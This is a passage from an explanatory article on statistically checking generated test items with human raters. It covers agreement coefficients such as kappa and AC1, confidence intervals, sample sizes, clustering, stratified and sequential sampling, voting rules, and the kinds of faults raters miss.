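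The objection is persuasive where the aim is to find faults. If the rare classification in Gwet's 125 cases is a rejected item, the two raters made seven rejections between them and agreed on none, so a coefficient near zero fairly describes how well they identified the same faults. The zeros in other studies have a similar explanation. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media posts to track harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 wherever one of its two annotators gave every instance the same verdict. Kappa is always zero in that case, because observed and expected agreement both equal the other annotator's rate for that verdict. A rater who approves everything may be right about nearly every item but has not shown that they can spot a fault.

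AC1's stability also has a drawback: it varies little between samples partly because it hardly responds to agreement on the rare verdict. If the two raters in the example had both rejected four items instead of two, both approved 86, and still split on ten, agreement on "invalid" would rise from 0.29 to 0.44 and kappa from 0.23 to 0.39. AC1 would fall slightly, from 0.885 to 0.880. Kappa does respond, but one or two items can change it substantially. With so few rejections, the counts are more informative than either coefficient.

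Verbal labels make the choice of coefficient look less important than it is. In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed labels for bands of kappa values, including "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40, "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" for anything higher. They acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied the bands to AC1 in a study of psychiatric diagnoses, and many others have done the same. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of how well models locate events in videos, uses them to describe an AC1 of 0.879 as "substantial to near-perfect". By these bands, agreement in the worked example is "fair" according to kappa and "almost perfect" according to AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against using the bands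 for AC1 at all.

### What does YourBench's 0.71 mean?

An AC1 can be converted to a kappa if the share of "valid" ratings is known. *YourBench* had three raters per question, but with two possible verdicts, the formulas for AC1 and Fleiss' kappa are the same as for two raters. Suppose 85% of the individual ratings were "valid". The expected agreement for AC1 is then 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, so an AC1 of 0.71 implies a raw agreement of 0.255 + 0.71 × 0.745, or about 0.784. The expected agreement for kappa is 0.745, so kappa is (0.784 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.15. The table gives the same calculation for 80% and the AC1 that raters would get by approving at random.

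| Share of ratings that were "valid" | Raw agreement implied by an AC1 of 0.71 | Implied kappa | AC1 from random approval at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

These figures are only an illustration, because the result depends heavily on the share of individual ratings that were "valid", while the paper's average of 85% is the share of *questions* that a majority of raters approved. The two shares can differ. Ajayi and colleagues found that 92% of individual labels were "correct", compared with 95% of majority verdicts.

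If a majority approved 85% of the questions and AC1 was 0.71, then between about 76% and 84% of the individual ratings must have been "valid", which narrows kappa to somewhere between 0.19 and 0.50. A kappa near 0.50 would mean that the raters often objected to the same questions, while one near 0.19 would mean that they mostly objected to different ones. The raters' verdicts are public, so anyone could calculate the actual kappa if the release keeps the three verdicts on each question separate.

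### What agreement cannot show

These measures all compare raters with each other, not with the source, so raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing. Gwet's model rules this out by assuming that any verdict that isn't a coin flip is correct. But raters can share a mistake because the instructions led them to it. For example, if the rating form has no question about quotations, a whole team could approve the clinic item with the wrong quotation and agree perfectly.

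Raters can also disagree through no fault of their own, since some items are borderline. James warns against treating all disagreement as noise, because some of it reflects legitimate differences in judgement.

Agreement within one group of raters also doesn't guarantee that another group would reach the same result. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, studied three published human evaluations of computer-written text. Two other teams had repeated each evaluation as part of a shared project, whose organisers kept the details as close as possible to the original. In all three cases, one team's results matched the original and the other team's contradicted it.

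| What people judged | Texts compared | Correlation with the original: matching team | Correlation with the original: contradicting team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether explanations of fact-checks covered the key points | 3 systems | 1.00 | −0.54 |
| Whether meeting summaries were informative | 6 systems and a human writer | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Whether basketball reports were coherent | 4 systems and a human writer | 0.93 | −0.57 |

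To break the tie, Huidrom and Belz gave the human raters' task to small panels of language models and averaged or combined the scores within each panel. The panels generally agreed with each other, with the original study and with the matching team. Huidrom and Belz conclude that the contradicting results are probably the unreliable ones. They suggest that a coding error may have scrambled the scores for the meeting summaries, because an unusual group of raters is unlikely to produce a correlation so close to zero. For the basketball reports, they suspect that someone accidentally reversed the signs of the scores.

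Neither error has been confirmed. The explanation for the meeting summaries is plausible, but the one for the basketball reports doesn't fit all the evidence. The same raters also judged grammar, and if the signs had been reversed, their grammar scores should have correlated negatively with the panels' scores too. Those correlations were weakly positive (0.13 and 0.36).

The panels' support for the original results is also weaker than it looks. A correlation across three systems has only three data points. For the meeting summaries, the nine panels drew on just six models, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence. Their correlations with the original ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, largely because nearly everyone scored the human-written summaries far above the rest. Without those summaries, the correlations drop to between about 0.2 and 0.6, when recalculated from the published averages.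 The matching human team's correlation with the original stays high, at 0.88. The best evidence for the original result is therefore that a second group of people reproduced it.

These studies compared average scores for whole systems and did not check test items, so they can't show how often the results of such a check would fail to reproduce. But they show that repeating a study can expose problems that an agreement coefficient would not reveal. If a coding error did scramble one team's scores after the rating was done, the published result would have been wrong even if the raters had agreed perfectly.

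### What a report should print

The full table of verdicts is the most useful thing a report can print. For two raters, that means the four counts in the worked example. For three raters and a yes-or-no verdict, it means the number of items that three, two, one or none of them approved. From these counts, a reader can work out any of the coefficients and the agreement on "invalid", and can see how few rejections the result depends on. James also asks for confidence intervals and a description of who rated what, and cites a survey of 591 language datasets in which many papers reported kappa without accounting for lopsided labels or sample size.

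An agreement coefficient can be hard to interpret without the full table of ratings, even when raw agreement is reported too. Ajayi and colleagues report that their first two evaluators agreed on 89% of items, with an AC1 of 0.85. Across all three pairs of evaluators, agreement was slightly lower, at 88%, but AC1 was higher, at 0.88. This could happen if the later labels were more concentrated in one category, or if the team calculated the two figures with different numbers of categories. Readers would need the full table for each pair to determine the reason.

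Reports should also give agreement separately for each criterion. Two raters who reject the same item count as agreeing, even if one objects to the quotation and the other thinks the question is ambiguous. If the raters agree well about clarity but poorly about quotations, the team knows which instruction to rewrite. *TenetBench* reports agreement separately for its three main judgements. For whether a response violated a professional norm, AC1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 across pairs of annotators.

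Finally, the report should state how the team settled disputes and calculate agreement from the verdicts given before they were settled. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports that its two annotators worked independently and then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus, and it calculates its coefficients from their original verdicts. The rule for settling disputes can also change the validity rate. In the worked example, 88% of the items are valid if one rejection fails an item, and 98% are valid if both raters have to reject it. If a third rater ruled on the ten disputed items, the rate could fall anywhere in that range.

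## How many items and raters does a check need?

Even raters who agree perfectly can't tell a team much if they have checked too few items. Suppose a pipeline has written 10,000 items, too many to read. The team can estimate the defect rate from a *simple random sample*, in which a program picks the items so that every group of that size is equally likely to be chosen.

### How large a random sample?

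If raters check 140 items and reject 14, the best estimate of the defect rate is 10%, but another 140 items would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a good method is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If raters reject a share p of n items, and z is 1.96, the interval is:

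[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 rejections in 140 items, this gives 6.1% to 16.1%, or between about 600 and 1,600 bad items in the full set.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). It fails when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. For example, if 74 of 77 items are valid, the interval's upper limit is above 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, calls the Wald interval unrealistic for small custom test sets.

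The simpler formula is still good enough for planning. To estimate a defect rate p within an acceptable margin of error d, a team needs z²p(1 − p)/d² items. At a defect rate of 10%, a margin of 5 points requires 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05², or about 138 items, and a margin of 3 points requires about 385. Halving the margin requires four times as many items. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same relation as p(1 − p) divided by the target variance, which here is (d/1.96)².

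The size of the benchmark hardly affects how many items need to be checked. Correcting for a set of only 10,000 items reduces the required sample from 385 to 371, and 385 would be enough for a million items.

| Items checked | 95% interval if raters reject 10% | Upper limit if they reject none | Bad items this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 6% | 600 |
| 140 | 6.1% to 16.1% | 2.1% | 210 |
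| 400 | 7.4% to 13.3% | 0.75% | 75 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 0.3% | 30 |

The last two columns use the *rule of three*, under which the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is about 3/n after n items without a defect. To see why, suppose that 300 of the 10,000 items are bad. Each random pick then has a 97% chance of being sound, and the chance that 100 picks are all sound is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So a clean sample of 100 doesn't rule out a defect rate of 3%. A team that wants to claim a rate below 1% needs about 300 items without a defect, or about 475 if it finds one.

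A count of zero still leaves uncertainty about the true rate. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied systems that look up documents before answering. As a side check, they had a language model judge 100 pairs of a document and a question that were supposed to be unrelated. It found no document that was fully relevant to its question, and they reported a rate of 0.0% with an interval of 0.0% to 0.0%. They had used a bootstrap, which estimates how much results vary by drawing new samples from the observed ones, and samples drawn from a hundred zeros contain only zeros. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3%. This is still below the 5% threshold they had set in advance, so their conclusion holds if the language model judged the pairs correctly. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for any sample under 100.

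### Subgroups use up a sample

A sample large enough to estimate the validity rate of a whole question set can be too small to compare the models that generated the questions. The 2,000 rated questions in *YourBench* would give its overall validity rate a margin of error of less than 2 percentage points. But if the questions were split evenly, at about 77 per model, the top model's rate of 0.96 would have an interval of roughly 0.89 to 0.99, and the third model's 0.91 an interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.96. The interval for their difference would be about −0.03 to 0.13, so the ratings don't show which model is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the study would have needed about 380 questions per model, or nearly 10,000 in all.

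The top score among many groups also tends to overstate that group's true rate. If all 26 models had a true validity rate of 0.85, the highest score on 77 questions would typically be about 0.92 or 0.93. Chance alone could therefore produce a score of 0.91, but it would not usually produce one as high as 0.96.

The same applies to subject areas, question types and difficulty levels. A team that wants to estimate the defect rate in each of four subject areas to within 5 percentage points needs about 138 items from each, or 552 in total.

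### Items that share a template or a rater

The formulas above also assume that verdicts are independent. That assumption can fail when a generator fills in templates, as in BigToM, a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. If a template is ambiguous, many of its items will be ambiguous, and a rater who has seen a few learns little from the rest.

The *design effect* measures the loss. For clusters of m items, it is:

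design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the within-cluster correlation, which is 0 if two items from one template are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the m verdicts in a cluster. That variance has m terms for the individual verdicts and m(m − 1) terms for pairs, and each pair term is ρ times as large as an individual term. The variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the verdicts were independent.

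Suppose the 10,000 items come from 400 templates with 25 items each, and raters check every item from 100 of the templates. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13. The 2,500 checked items then give about as much information as 190 independent ones, and the correct interval is 3.6 times as wide as the one from the ordinary formula. Checking only five items from each of the same 100 templates would take a fifth of the work and give about as much information as 167 independent items.

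A simple random sample of items from all 400 templates avoids the problem if the team only wants the defect rate of these 10,000 items. But if it wants to predict how the pipeline will do with new templates, the clustering matters however it picks the items. Source documents can also form clusters. A rater will usually learn more about the whole set by checking four items from each of five reports than twenty items from one, even if each report takes an hour to read.

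Verdicts also cluster by rater, because some raters are stricter than others. If two people check 200 items each, a correlation of only 0.02 between verdicts from the same person gives a design effect of about 5. The 400 verdicts then provide about as much information as 80 independent ones about what other raters would have decided. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found in simulations that giving separate batches of items to separate groups of raters increased the variance and therefore the budget needed for a significant result.

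Ignoring correlation can make an interval badly wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested this with repeated judgements by a language model. At a correlation of 0.25, intervals that assumed independence contained the true error rate only 48% to 59% of the time. Intervals that allowed for the correlation contained it 93% to 97% of the time.

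### Checking more of the suspicious items

A team often knows something about the items before anyone rates them, such as which ones had weak quotation scores. *Stratified sampling* uses this information to divide the items into groups, or strata, and then draws a random sample from each.

Suppose a program flags 1,000 of the 10,000 items as suspicious, and 550 of these are defective, compared with 450 of the other 9,000. The most efficient split, Neyman allocation, divides the ratings in proportion to each group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's defect rate. This product is about 497 for the flagged items and 1,962 for the rest, a ratio of roughly one to four. With 400 ratings, the team would check 80 flagged items and 320 others.

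If raters reject 44 of the 80 and 16 of the 320, they have rejected 60 items out of 400, or 15%. That isn't the defect rate, because flagged items make up a fifth of the sample but only a tenth of the set. The team has to weight each stratum by its true size:

0.1 × 44/80 + 0.9 × 16/320 = 0.055 + 0.045 = 10%

The margin is about 2.4 points, compared with 2.9 for a simple random sample of 400. A simple random sample would need nearly 600 items to match that. The raters also see more defects, which helps if the team wants to learn what is going wrong.

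The team doesn't know the defect rates in advance, so it has to estimate them from a pilot or from automatic scores. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* notes that dividing items by a model's confidence helps only when the resulting groups differ in accuracy. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses automatic scores to predict where human verdicts will vary, and assigns more ratings there. In one of its datasets, human verdicts didn't vary in the five lowest-scoring strata, so ratings collected there were largely wasted. But in another case, scores very close to 1 cut a stratum's quota from 25 ratings to five. If such scores are overconfident, raters will check too few of the items that most need checking.

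A team can also oversample flagged items too heavily. If the team spent 380 of its 400 ratings on flagged items, each of the 20 unflagged items it rated would represent 450 items in the set. One more rejection among those 20 would raise the estimate by 4.5 points, and the margin would grow to between 8 and 9 points.

A split that suits one question may not suit another. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) estimates sums of money from administrative texts, using the same sample for an overall total and five yearly totals. It discusses a split that limits the worst loss of precision on any of these six totals but makes the overall total slightly less precise. A team that wants both an overall defect rate and a rate for each subject area has to make the same kind of compromise.

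### Stopping early

A team can't simply recalculate the ordinary interval after each batch and stop when it likes the result, even if the first few dozen items are nearly all sound or nearly all bad and finishing the sample seems wasteful. Each look is another chance to be misled, so with five evenly spaced looks, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of about 14%.

A sequential rule allows for this by fixing the stopping points in advance. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed one that suits a decision to accept or reject a whole set. The team first chooses an acceptable defect rate, say 5%, an unacceptable one, say 15%, and a risk of error, say 5% in either direction. It then keeps a running score that starts at 1:

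- For each defective item, multiply the score by 0.15/0.05 = 3.
- For each sound item, multiply it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895.
- Reject the set if the score reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), and accept it if the score falls to 1/19.

The score is the probability of the results so far if 15% of items are defective, divided by their probability if 5% are. The rule rejects the set if the first three items are all defective and accepts it if the first 27 are all sound. Each defect raises the number of sound items needed for acceptance by about ten. On average, the rule takes about 50 items when the true rate is 5% and about 40 when it is 15%, while a fixed sample with the same risks needs about 90. The items have to be checked in random order.

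The stopping rule supports a decision but does not give a precise estimate. A run of 27 sound items is strong evidence against a defect rate of 15%, but such a run would still happen about 6% of the time if the rate were 10%. A team that wants to publish a validity rate should use a fixed sample or an interval that accounts for the stopping rule.

### More items or more raters?

A team that can collect 900 ratings can have 900 items rated once or 300 items rated three times. Most published work on this choice is about comparing models or systems, and much of it favours more items with fewer ratings each.

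Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied how to use human labels to tell which of two classifiers (programs that sort examples into two classes) is better. They proved that, with a large enough budget and some assumptions about the labelling errors, one label on each of many examples is more likely to identify the better classifier than majority votes on fewer examples. In a simplified version of the argument, each label is correct with probability q, and the better classifier's expected lead is proportional to 2q − 1. A majority vote of three multiplies this lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Labelling three times as many examples instead reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is a bigger gain. Dorner and Hardt also calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings at smaller sizes, and single labels consistently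 did best.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same recommendation from real ratings. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems on 181 documents, with three raters for each translation. The team simulated smaller studies by sampling these ratings, then measured how often all the significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in another. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings each and half as many documents. The raters were experts familiar with the task, so the result may not hold for less experienced people.

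*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) made a similar choice, without testing it, in a shared evaluation of cited answers. Systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, but raters judged only the first so that they could cover more topics.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the number of items and raters needed depends on the measure. They used patterns from five sets of real human ratings to simulate raters and two models, one noisier than the other. They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item. The table shows the smallest budget that revealed a significant difference between the models at one noise level, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

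| Ratings of | Matching the majority: budget | Raters per item | Matching the spread of opinion: budget | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work in *Building better AI benchmarks* and say that capturing the range of human opinion often takes more than ten raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* reports even higher numbers of raters when the simulation tracks each rater's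 habits. On one measure, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments.

A team checking test items shouldn't adopt these numbers uncritically. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers about eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 raters per item covers a single tweet. So few items might reveal a difference between two simulated models, but eight can't represent a benchmark of 10,000. Pandita and colleagues also found that the narrowest confidence intervals for the spread of opinion came with ten raters or fewer. The spread matters most when people can reasonably differ, as they do about offensiveness but usually don't about whether a passage states a number.

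None of this work settles how many items and raters are needed to estimate a defect rate. Dorner and Hardt make an exception for cases where a precise error rate matters more than a ranking. Rater mistakes that affect both sides of a comparison equally can leave the ranking intact but still distort an estimated rate. Suppose that 10% of items are defective, and that each rater catches 80% of the defects and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound items. A single rater will then reject 0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5% of items on average, however many they check. If three raters make their mistakes independently, the majority will reject 9.6% on average, much closer to the true 10%.

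With 900 ratings, the typical error from bias and chance combined is about 2.7 points for 900 items rated once and 1.7 points for 300 items rated three times. With 90 ratings, chance matters more, and the typical error is 4.3 points for 90 items rated once and 5.4 points for 30 items rated three times. The two designs have equal error at around 250 ratings in this example, but that number would change with different error rates. If raters tend to miss the same problems, adding raters per item won't help much, however many ratings are collected.

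Wrong rejections distort the measured defect rate most when defects are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows this for a language model that labels online content, and the same arithmetic applies to human raters. If 1% of items are defective and raters catch them all but also reject 2% of the sound ones, the measured defect rate will be about 3%.

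A sensible compromise is to have one person rate most of the sample and three people rate a random part of it, to see how much single ratings can be trusted. Dorner and Hardt suggest collecting several labels on a small batch at the start, so the team can fix unclear instructions before the main check. If several people rate an item and the aim is to know what a typical rater thinks, *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) recommends scoring against each rater separately and averaging the scores, because a majority vote can bias the result.

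### Samples that aren't random

All the intervals above depend on random selection. A *convenience sample* consists of whatever is easiest to check, such as the first 100 items in the file, the shortest ones or the ones that look interesting. The Wilson formula will produce an interval from such a sample, but the interval doesn't describe the full set.

Checking more items doesn't correct a biased sample. Suppose that 10,000 items are split evenly between short and long documents, and that 4% of the items from short documents and 16% of those from long documents are defective. The overall defect rate is 10%. A team that checks 1,000 items from short documents will probably get an interval of about 3% to 5%, which is narrow but excludes the overall rate. A random sample of 140 from all 10,000 items would be far more useful.

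Letting raters skip items they find confusing can also bias a random sample, because the skipped items will probably include more than their share of defects. The team should count and report the skipped items, or give them to another rater. It should also publish the random seed, the number that lets others reproduce the selection.

A hand-picked sample, like Park and colleagues' 50 biomedical questions, can still establish a minimum number of defects. If raters confirm 30 defects in the sample, the full set contains at least 30.

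### What can 50 items support?

Small human samples are common, and Levy and colleagues are unusually frank about theirs. They compared 122 configurations of a system that answers questions from documents, using a language model to score how well each answer kept to its documents. Two experts independently rated 50 answers to check the scores.

The paper calls this sample "under-powered" for confirming how the configurations rank. The sample averages 0.4 rated answers per configuration, so most configurations had none. The paper estimates the standard error of a correlation at this sample size to be about 0.14. It therefore uses the experts' ratings only to show that the automatic scores track human judgement on individual answers.

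Fifty answers are enough for that limited claim. The correlation between the first expert's ratings and the automatic scores was 0.83, with a confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.90 if the answers are treated as a random sample. The relationship is clearly strong, but fifty answers are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.75 from one of 0.85.

A random sample of 50 items would distinguish a defect rate of 10% from one of 40%, but not from one of 15%. It is better suited to finding common faults than to measuring the defect rate precisely. A fault that affects 5% of items has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in the sample, while one that affects 1% has only a 39% chance. So 50 items is a reasonable first round for testing the instructions and repairing the pipeline. The team should then draw a new sample to measure the defect rate, because the repairs will have changed it.

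## Which faults do human raters miss?

Checking more items with more raters reduces random error, but it does little to catch faults that nearly every rater overlooks, such as a single false statement in an otherwise accurate text.

### One false sentence among several

By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. Suppose a three-sentence summary has one unfaithful sentence, and each faithful sentence scores 1 and each unfaithful one 0. Under the strict definition, the summary gets its lowest sentence score, 0. The mean is 0.67, which looks more like a pass. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that when people give one overall verdict, their judgments are closer to the mean than to the minimum.

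To test this, they used five language models as automatic graders (three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B) and had each judge every sentence against its source. For each grader and dataset, they correlated the human labels with the minimum of the sentence grades and with the mean. If people apply the strict rule and the grader makes no mistakes, the minimum always equals the human label, so their correlation is 1. The mean's correlation is lower because the mean varies among unfaithful summaries while the label stays at 0. It is about 0.95 for three-sentence summaries in which each sentence has a 90% chance of being faithful.

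Grader mistakes complicate the comparison, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but the mean only slightly. If the grader in this example misjudges 10% of sentences, the correlation becomes higher for the mean (0.592) than for the minimum (0.586), even though the raters were perfectly strict. The test therefore works only if the grader's error rate is below a threshold, which depends on the length of the texts and the share of faithful sentences. To estimate the error rates, an author labelled the sentences in 25 texts from each dataset. The estimates ranged from 10% to 29%, and each was below the threshold for its dataset.

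| Dataset | Texts | Average sentences | Error threshold | Graders for which the mean won | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 news summaries | 3.3 | 17.5% | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 texts, mostly answers to questions | 2.1 | 32.2% | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 summaries of reports, papers, news and meetings | 8.5 | None below 50% | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
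| HaluEval | 20,000 news summaries, half of them deliberately false | 3.6 | None below 50% | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |

Many of the gaps between the minimum and the mean were small. For Qwen3 32B, the most accurate grader overall, the correlations on AggreFact-CNN were 0.39 for the minimum and 0.41 for the mean. But a small gap doesn't rule out averaging by the raters. In a simulation of that dataset, the correlation for the mean was only 0.03 higher even when 60% of the labels followed an averaging rule.

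The last column of the table comes from a manual audit. Zhang and colleagues looked for texts labelled faithful in which each of the five graders had flagged at least one sentence, not necessarily the same one. One of them then checked the sentences that all five graders had flagged, in up to 25 of these texts per dataset. Of the 78 sentences checked, 61 were unfaithful.

The audit is good evidence that summaries labeled "faithful" can contain false sentences, but the study's explanation is less convincing. Nobody rated the 10,000 HaluEval summaries labeled "faithful". The dataset's creators assumed that the published summaries of news stories were faithful, but some contain stray website text, such as links to other stories. The 24 confirmed errors therefore show that this assumption was wrong, but they are not evidence that raters average across sentences.

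AggreFact-Other has a different problem. The author marked 33 of its 61 sampled sentences as unclear or fragments, often because a program had split the text badly. The graders' error rates exclude these sentences, but the correlations still include such fragments, and false alarms there hurt the minimum most. The author also found that only 4% of the sampled texts mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, and the minimum and mean can differ only on such texts. The maximum, which would pass a text with just one faithful sentence, beat the minimum for all five graders. Nobody judges faithfulness that way, so false alarms probably explain much of this result.

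About 60% of the human labels in AggreFact-CNN came from projects whose annotators had marked specific errors rather than recorded an overall impression. The error rates are also uncertain. On AggreFact-CNN, the confidence interval for every grader extends above the threshold.

A follow-up analysis used human labels for single sentences from two other datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench. A language model split each sentence into about five claims, and the mean did better in all ten comparisons. However, when an author checked ten suspicious sentences from each dataset, only four from one and five from the other contained real errors, so false alarms may have affected these comparisons too.

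Some of the real errors that raters missed were small. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another described a vote as unanimous when the source said only that "the ayes have it". A third said that the collection of sales tax had risen by 40%, when it had risen to 40% from 32% a year earlier.

### Rating each claim separately

Raters who give each item a single overall verdict can miss a false claim in a long answer key. If each key makes five claims, and each claim has a 97% chance of being correct, about 14% of items will contain at least one false claim, and nearly all of those will contain only one. Raters who pass a key when most of it is right would approve over 99% of the items, so the reported validity rate would be 99% instead of 86%.

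The safer method is to list the claims, ask raters to judge each one, and have a program reject the item if any claim fails. Suppose the key is "The clinic threw away 14 vials in April because a power cut had warmed the refrigerator." The number and the cause are right, but the month in the passage is March. A rater who is asked separately about the month has to check it against the passage.

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the strict rule to 750 summaries by ten language models. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting this kind of error, marked each suspicious stretch of text and explained what was wrong with it. Each annotator's label for a whole summary was the worst label they had given to any stretch in it. The annotation tool helped by highlighting the source sentences closest in meaning to the text they selected.

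Even so, agreement in the first round, when annotators worked alone, was sometimes as low as zero. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues conclude that even experienced professionals can miss such errors. The researchers deliberately chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so ordinary items should be easier to judge.

Rating smaller pieces also doesn't help if the rater misreads the source. In *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), three freelancers judged every sentence in 96 summaries of short stories. They agreed very closely (Fleiss' kappa was 0.85) and identified 35 unfaithful summaries. Three of the authors then read all the summaries and discussed every disagreement. They identified 43, including 19 the freelancers had missed, but missed 11 the freelancers had caught. A third procedure brought the total to 60, so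 the freelancers had found 58% of the known cases.

The errors that raters missed were mostly small details or twists of meaning. One summary said that a man rejected a woman and insulted her, but in the story the insult came from his husband. Another described a narrator who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, but in the story the narrator says "Her heart was mine" shortly before cutting it out.

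### What does a vote remove?

Teams usually combine several raters' verdicts by a vote, and the voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 items are defective, and three raters judge every item independently. Each rater catches 60% of the defective items and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

A majority catches a defect if exactly two or all three raters flag it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. If one flag is enough to remove an item, a defect survives only if all three raters miss it, so the probability of catching it is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. The same formulas, with 0.05 in place of 0.6 and 0.95 in place of 0.4, give the share of the 9,000 sound items that would be lost.

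| Rule | Defective items removed | Sound items removed | Defect rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one rater judges each item | 600 | 450 | 4.5% |
| Remove if all three flag it | 216 | 1 | 8.0% |
| Remove if at least two flag it | 648 | 65 | 3.8% |
| Remove if anyone flags it | 936 | 1,284 | 0.8% |

A majority vote among three raters mainly keeps sound items from being wrongly rejected. It takes three times the work of a single rater but removes only 48 more defects. For subtle faults, it is worse than a single rater. If each rater has a 30% chance of noticing a fault, a majority will notice it only 21.6% of the time.

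Removing every item that one rater flags leaves far fewer defects, but more than half of the removed items are sound. Losing sound items may not matter when a new one costs about a cent, unless the deletions make the test easier. A team can keep most of them by sending all 2,220 flagged items to a careful second reader instead of deleting them.

These figures assume that the raters' mistakes are independent. In the worst case, all three catch the same 600 defects and miss the same 400. Each rater still catches 60%, but every voting rule now removes the same 600 defects, and adding more raters who miss the other 400 would not help.

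In a milder, more realistic case, each rater catches 90% of an obvious half of the defects and 30% of a subtle half, which still averages 60%. A majority vote then removes 594 defects instead of 648. Removing everything flagged at least once takes out 828 instead of 936, which leaves 64 defects in the original case and 172 in this one. Nearly all of the 172 are subtle.

When two groups check the same items separately, their results can be used to estimate how many defects both missed. In the story study, the authors caught 24 of the 35 unfaithful summaries that the freelancers found, or 69%. If they caught the same share of all unfaithful summaries, the 43 they found would imply a total of about 63. The two groups together found 54, so both would have missed about nine. The estimated total is too low if both groups tend to miss the same faults. The groups should therefore differ in background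 or method, which is why Subbiah and colleagues recommend using several kinds of rater and procedure.

### Knowledge and attention

Subbiah and colleagues also compared groups of raters before choosing one. They asked four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, and four from the freelance site Upwork whether each summary was faithful. A summary passed if at least three of the four approved it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the Upwork workers 64%. The authors did the same task and passed 45%. By the end of the study, 37.5% of the summaries counted as faithful. The summaries were of short stories from an internet forum, which require no special knowledge, so the gap between the two groups of workers probably reflects care and reading skill.

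Checking other material does require subject knowledge. In a pilot for *FaithBench*, annotators struggled with summaries about European sports because they didn't know the terminology. The team removed those passages, along with others that contradicted themselves. Removing them was a reasonable way to protect the labels, but the finished test can't measure how models handle the removed subjects. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, avoids crowd workers, citing an earlier finding that they disagree with experts on 25% of judgements about question quality. Its labels come from computer science researchers with experience of such tests.

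### Raters who see a machine's verdict

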